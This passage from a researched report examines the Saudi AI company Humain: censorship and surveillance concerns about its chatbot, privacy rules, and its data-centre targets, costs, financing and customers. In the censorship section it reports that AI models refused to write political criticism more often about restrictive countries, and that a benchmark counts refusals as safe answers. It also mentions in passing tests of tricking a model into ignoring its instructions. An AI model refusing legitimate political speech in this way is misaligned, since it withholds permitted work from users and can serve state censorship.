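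US export controls offer little protection against domestic surveillance in Saudi Arabia. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is aimed at customers from China and other embargoed countries, so a Saudi ministry could rent Humain's chips without triggering it. The licence conditions might address such use, but they are unpublished.

### How Humain Chat handles politics

Humain took over ALLaM and the chatbot from the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a government agency. Gizmodo's *Saudi AI firm launches halal chatbot*, citing Bloomberg, raised the possibility that the app would therefore comply with state censorship requests. Outsiders could test this fairly easily, but nobody seems to have published a test.

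Existing evaluations do not settle the question. Nacar gave Humain Chat 23 prompts, five times each, and had three other AI models score the answers. Answers to the safety prompts averaged 4.54 out of 5, but those prompts covered matters such as attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The paper mentions "sensitive history queries" in passing and has no category for politics.

*Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a rival family of Arabic models, reports how ALLaM-7B, a smaller model that SDAIA developed, answered "governmental" and "oppositional" questions. About 94% of its answers to the first group and 96% to the second counted as safe. An answer counted as safe if it was unbiased and attacked nobody, or if the model refused to reply. A model that declined every question about the royal family would get a perfect score on those questions, so the benchmark cannot distinguish balanced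 answers from censorship.

Even if a model refused to criticise the crown prince, that would not prove Saudi interference. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies, including Meta, to write flyers and poems criticising various governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer countries, according to the board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* lists Saudi Arabia among the restrictive countries. Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders such as Mohammed bin Salman, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. The board could not determine the cause, which might be the training data or deliberate restrictions.

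A fair test would give Humain Chat and Western models the same requests about Saudi Arabia and several other countries. If Humain Chat avoided Saudi subjects far more than the Western models did, that would be good evidence that the cause was specific to Humain, but it would not show whether the government had asked for this avoidance.

### Privacy rules and Amin's answers

Amin's main assurance on privacy is that Humain keeps users' data in Saudi Arabia. A month after the app's launch, he said in EnterpriseAM's *Humain CEO Tareq Amin on Saudi’s AI transformation* that Saudi servers provided "data sovereignty and security" and gave users confidence that Humain followed the kingdom's privacy standards. This is a sensible answer for a bank that worries about American or Chinese access, but it doesn't help a dissident who worries about access by the Saudi government.

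The standards he referred to include the Personal Data Protection Law, and Humain promised full compliance when it launched the app, according to Campaign Middle East's *Saudi welcomes HUMAIN Chat*. The privacy policy of the Saudi investment ministry, MISA (2024), names SDAIA as the competent authority for that law. The agency that began the ALLaM project therefore supervises how Humain handles its users' data. SDAIA's president also publicly praised the app at its launch and credited the crown prince's vision, as MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA Chief Praises Launch of HUMAIN Chat, Saudi Arabia’s Arabic AI App* (2025) reported. Because of these ties, SDAIA has little incentive to investigate Humain.

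ADHRB said in June 2025 that Saudi Arabia's only AI-specific rules were unenforceable guidelines. The kingdom also has a Responsible AI Policy, which the OECD describes as guidance on managing risks such as bias, privacy violations and misuse. Such guidance may help well-meaning companies manage these risks, but it is unlikely to restrain a security agency.

Humain says in its App Store listing that it may collect contact details and usage data linked to a person's identity. It may also collect "user content", which would normally include what people type, without linking it to them. Even unlinked conversations can identify someone who mentions a name or workplace. Humain also advertises in the listing that the app remembers users' conversations and preferences. It doesn't explain how the app does this while keeping the content separate from their identities, though storing the memory on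 the phone would be one way.

Amin has spoken about trust in general terms. He told Fast Company Middle East that trust "is what determines whether AI is adopted at scale", and the magazine reported that Humain builds it through partnerships, compliance with national regulations, and transparency in training and evaluating its models. Humain has disclosed that more than 600 experts and 250 evaluators helped refine ALLaM. Those numbers don't show how the evaluators were to treat criticism of the government, which a sceptical user would want to know.

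He also said that Humain works closely with policymakers so that technology and regulation advance together. That may well help the company avoid unworkable rules, but the rights groups see a close relationship between Humain and the government as part of the problem.

Amin does not appear to have answered these groups publicly. His interviews with Fast Company Middle East, EnterpriseAM and Semafor do not mention surveillance, censorship or what Humain would do if a Saudi security agency asked for someone's conversations. The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies publish their policies on government demands to restrict content and explain how they have responded. Humain could do this for demands to censor content and demands for user data, if the Saudi government allowed it.

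## Promised size, money and customers

The worries about China and surveillance matter more if Humain becomes as large as it plans. By December 2026 the company had announced gigawatts of data centres, but it does not appear to have published how many megawatts it was running.

### What Humain has announced

The main targets came out over eighteen months:

- In May 2025 NVIDIA announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, using several hundred thousand of its chips.
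- In August 2025 Semafor reported that Humain planned 1.9 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034.
- In November 2025 Humain and Nvidia announced up to 600,000 chips over three years. Some of these are for sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*.
- By early 2026 Humain had a framework agreement with xAI for a site of at least 500 megawatts. MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi AI Champion Humain Secures $1.2 Billion To Supercharge National Infrastructure* also lists 200 megawatts of Qualcomm systems and a 1-gigawatt joint venture with center3, a subsidiary of the Saudi telecoms group stc.
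- In November 2026 PIF and Aramco gave the 2030 target as 3 gigawatts, in the release that Abdel Azim reproduced.

Humain also has a $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 megawatts within five years (Fortune, 2025). Adding all of these deals together would probably count some capacity twice. For example, the xAI site could well use Nvidia chips, and center3 may supply buildings for chips counted under another deal.

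Humain's 2030 target grew from 1.9 to 3 gigawatts, and the company does not seem to have explained why. Both figures were in use in the same week of September 2026, when Hancock (2026), in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*, gave the lower one and Amin told Martin that Humain was building "towards 3 gigawatts".

The broadest aim is to rank third in computing, behind the United States and China. Martin describes it more loosely, as a bet that Saudi Arabia can join those two as an AI superpower. Without a measure such as chips or megawatts, nobody can say how close Humain is to that aim.

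### What is running

Besides the AMD systems that went live by August 2026, Humain has a cloud service running on Nvidia's B300 chips. According to Middle East AI News, the Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. Humain says customers are using more than 90% of the cluster, but the report does not give the cluster's size. It was evidently below 35 megawatts, because Humain hoped to reach that size by mid-2027.

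Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data-centre capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 in 2021, according to official Saudi data. Hancock cites these figures in an article about Humain, but they cover every operator in the country, and Humain's share is not public.

Humain's first large capacity was due in the second quarter of 2026. Amin had told Semafor the previous August that he had secured the electricity for a 100-megawatt data centre, to be delivered in 2026. By early December there was no sign of a public announcement that it had opened.

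In October 2026 Humain was still seeking a builder for a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). If this is the site that was due in 2026, it is very late; otherwise, that site is unaccounted for. Humain could have opened it quietly for a private customer, though that would be unusual for a company that announces so much.

Humain and the developer DataVolt have started building a data centre at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the first 100 megawatts should be available in 2028. DataVolt's original agreement for the site, made before Humain was founded, called for 15 times as much capacity, 1.5 gigawatts, to be operating by then.

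MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026) reports that a joint venture of Egyptian and Indian contractors won a contract in October to build a Humain data centre in Riyadh. This is better evidence of progress than the much larger project in MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). Humain is delivering the larger project through "early contractor involvement", which does not commit it to building 6 gigawatts. Under this arrangement, a builder usually helps with the design before the parties agree a final price.

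To reach 3 gigawatts by the end of 2030, Humain would have to add roughly 750 megawatts a year, starting now. That is nearly twice the 400 or so megawatts that all Saudi operators together added in the whole period from 2021 to early 2026.

### The 84-megawatt plan

Humain came closest to giving a delivery schedule in October 2026, when it announced up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity, or about 27,000 GPUs. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 megawatts would go to an unnamed American customer.

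EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) relays the rest of The National's breakdown. The first phase is 14 megawatts of B300 systems, to be deployed from late 2026. The other 70 megawatts will use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. The American customer's part is targeted for June 2027, and Humain's own cloud service should get the remaining 20 megawatts a month or two later. Both Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements.

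Some of the 84 megawatts may not be new. If the B300 systems are also for the cloud service, the service's share comes to 34 megawatts, almost exactly what Humain had already planned for mid-2027. The company has not said whether the 84 megawatts count towards its earlier targets.

The plan still shows how much power Humain expects each chip to need. Dividing 84 megawatts by 27,000 GPUs gives about 3.1 kilowatts each, presumably including the chip's share of the servers and other equipment. The figure is about 2.3 kilowatts for a B300 and 3.3 for a Vera Rubin, so it will change again with later chips.

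| | At 2.3 kW per chip (B300) | At 3.1 kW (plan's average) | At 3.3 kW (Vera Rubin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for 35,000 chips | 82 MW | 109 MW | 117 MW |
| Power for 600,000 chips | 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Chips to fill 3 GW | 1.3 million | 960,000 | 900,000 |

At the plan's average power per chip, the 600,000 chips would need about 1.9 gigawatts. That is as much as Humain's original target for 2030, though some of the chips are meant for the United States.

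Even the 84-megawatt plan could exceed the American limit by itself. It involves fewer than 35,000 chips, but the limit is measured in GB300 equivalents, and the plan's Vera Rubin chips are newer and faster. If Commerce counted each one as more than about 1.4 GB300s, the plan would be over the limit, unless the American customer bought its chips under a separate approval.

*Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* (Martin, 2026) quotes Amin as saying "I don't see any obstacles" to getting the chips. He said that the AI partnership the US and Saudi governments announced in Washington in 2025 gives Humain access to all the semiconductors it needs. The governments have not published the details, so this claim rests on his word, and the only public figure is still 35,000 chips.

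### What 3 gigawatts would cost

Amin declined to give a total when asked how much capital Humain needed. He told Martin to assume the industry average of $11 to $12 million per megawatt, which comes to $33 to $36 billion for 3 gigawatts. He did not say whether the average included chips, which makes a very large difference to the total.

It almost certainly does not. MEED estimates the contract for the 100-megawatt Riyadh site at $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt, for engineering, equipment and construction. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), an investment newsletter from Nexithon Technologies, puts Humain's separate 250-megawatt contract with the Saudi company Al Moammar Information Systems at more than 8.77 billion riyals, or about $9.4 million per megawatt. If buildings alone cost this much, Amin's figure leaves almost nothing for GPUs.

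The chips cost at least as much again. In November 2026 Humain agreed a loan of up to $293 million for GPUs to fill about 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies. That is $11.7 million per megawatt, and the real price could be higher because the loan may not cover the whole purchase. The AMD deal, at $10 billion for 500 megawatts, works out at $20 million per megawatt, about the expected cost of a building and chips together.

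3 gigawatts of working computers would probably cost at least $60 to $70 billion, roughly double what Amin's figure suggests. Humain would not have to pay all of it, since Amin says the largest cloud companies buy their own GPUs for the sites Humain builds for them. How much of the 3 gigawatts he expects to lease on those terms is not public.

### Who will pay

PIF financed most of Humain's early growth, but it now wants the companies it owns to need less of its money. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that this explains Humain's planned share listing at least as much as any wish to cash in. Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. He has since begun assembling a team to prepare for the listing, though Arab News reported in September 2026 that the offering had no definite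 timetable or size.

Davis sees advantages in a listing, including permanent capital and cheaper debt. But he said the timing is difficult, because a 2029 listing would put Humain before investors "mid-construction, with most of its capex still ahead of it." Its largest data centres would not yet have earned anything.

Amin's answer on money is that outsiders will provide most of it. He told Martin that Humain had not yet reached his goal of 70% from third parties but was "getting close". Nobody can check this without Humain's accounts. The public commitments give only a rough idea:

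- Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash counts as shareholders' money.
- AirTrunk, a data-centre company that Blackstone owns with a Canadian pension fund, is working with Humain on an initial investment of about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025). Amin describes the whole sum as a commitment from Blackstone.
- The National Infrastructure Fund, or Infra, a Saudi state lender, has agreed to lend up to $667 million, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports.

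These come to about $6.3 billion, less than a fifth of even the lower cost estimate. Third parties account for 58% if Infra counts as one, and 48% otherwise. PIF's own spending on Humain would lower those shares, and any unannounced loans to Humain would raise them. Whether Infra counts matters because a company could reach 70% by borrowing from other parts of the Saudi state, which would not show that private investors believed in it.

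Humain is also trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. Al Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper, reported from unnamed sources that the money would help finance the 250 megawatts Humain is building with Al Moammar.

The Infra loans show some progress. In January 2026, Humain and Infra had only non-binding terms for up to $1.2 billion, according to SpaceDaily's *Press Release from Business Wire* (2026). Ten months later, they had signed loans for just over half that amount. Nexithon Technologies notes that neither side has disclosed the interest rate, the length of the loans or how much Humain has drawn.

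Other investors may well follow. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that if about half the announced capacity is built, the kingdom's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt. The firm says Saudi Arabia has 12 watts of data-centre capacity per person, against about 50 in the UAE and the United States. That shows room to grow, but it does not prove that customers will come, because people in Riyadh can use a data centre in Dubai or Virginia.

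### Whether the customers are there

In August 2025 Amin told Semafor that Humain had sold all the capacity in its existing data centres and those under construction. A year later he told Martin, "My entire capacity is sold before it's deployed."

Even if Humain has sold out its first clusters, it may not find enough customers for the later ones. Its running capacity is small, and filling a few dozen megawatts is much easier than filling 3,000. Semafor linked to a warning from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that the kingdom could repeat China's data-centre boom, in which nearly 80% of the computing power goes unused.

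Amin's claim also depends on what he means by "sold", since most of the public contracts are less firm than the word suggests. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, has agreed to take up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, half of the first stage, but Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* calls this a preliminary framework agreement. No customer for the other half appears to have been announced. The American company in the 84-megawatt plan also had not signed a final agreement in October, a month after Amin said that everything was sold.

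Amin told Martin that Humain had been able to borrow faster "because all of these offtakes are bankable", meaning that banks will lend against its customers' contracts. The Infra loans only weakly support this claim. According to Nexithon Technologies, Infra requires customers for at least half of a project's capacity, but they can still be in "advanced negotiation" when Infra agrees to lend. A large loan from a private bank, secured on a named customer's contract, would be much better evidence.

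Some of the demand also comes from companies that Humain invests in. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, and xAI is the intended customer for its 500-megawatt site. Amin also plans a venture fund of $10 billion or more that will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or bring staff to the kingdom. Soliman described the fund to Hancock as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper" that would steer demand to Saudi machines. Demand from companies that Humain funds is poor evidence that others would pay for its computing with their own money. Still, investing in customers could be a sensible way to start an industry, and Amin says the xAI stake has been very profitable.

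Amin says that Humain's computing is about 30% cheaper than elsewhere because energy and land are cheap, and that the energy ministry has committed 16 gigawatts of power. If the price advantage is real, it should attract customers without Humain investing in them. There appears to be no public price comparison to confirm it.

The agreement with Washington also limits who those customers can be. According to Amin, Humain will not allow anyone to train Chinese frontier models on its computers, although it may run Chinese open models for its customers. Humain therefore loses some potentially large contracts. The ban addresses the fear of remote access more directly than his promise to avoid Huawei does. If Humain is keeping to it, MiniMax's engineers probably did not train humain-m3 on Humain's chips. But the agreement is unpublished, so outsiders cannot see how it defines a Chinese frontier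 model or who checks.

Amin responds to the fear of empty data centres by saying he will not build too far ahead of demand. He told Martin that lenders always ask first who will buy the capacity. His recent borrowing only partly fits this. The GPU loan covers only 25 megawatts, but a second loan, of up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt. Building the grid first is reasonable because it takes so long and would cost far less than a data centre if it went unused.

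If Humain builds only as fast as customers sign contracts, its 2030 target of 3 gigawatts is harder to interpret. The target is then a guess about demand, and missing it could be a sign of good management. The crown prince could also order Amin to build faster, whether or not Humain had customers.

Amin admits that the project was once mostly talk. He told Martin that what he was describing a year earlier "was a PowerPoint", but that people can now see it for themselves. This is the easiest of his replies to check. The construction at Oxagon and the Ministry of Commerce's use of the cloud service support him, though only a small part of what was in the presentation is visible so far.

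### After the Iran war

In early March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Hancock reports that these were the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a big American technology company's data centres. Amazon moved customers' work to other regions and warned that repairs would take a long time. Hancock thought the security situation could make it hard for Humain to find long-term customers.

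Amin told Martin that Humain was strengthening its data centres' defences, using what Aramco had learned from protecting oil facilities, and that the sites were spread across the country. He said he had seen no drop in demand from AI companies. Cohere's agreement to use Humain's computing offers some support for this, because Cohere signed it in July, after the attacks. The only other evidence is Amin's own statement, and he would be unlikely to publicise a customer's withdrawal.

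Spreading out the sites is a good defence, since one strike could then destroy only a small part of the total capacity. But Humain's larger plans would concentrate it. The Oxagon campus is meant to grow to 1.5 gigawatts, half of the 2030 target, and the proposed 6-gigawatt campus would have about as much capacity as Humain hopes to have in the whole kingdom by 2034. Amazon could also send its customers' work to data centres in other countries. Humain will be less able to do this until it has substantial capacity abroad, such as the sites it plans in the United States.

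Humain told Bloomberg around the start of September 2026 that the war had not changed its timetable. Very few of its target dates have arrived yet, so it is hard to show that the company is behind. The clearest target that has come due is the 100-megawatt data centre planned for 2026, and Humain could answer much of the doubt by saying whether it is open.
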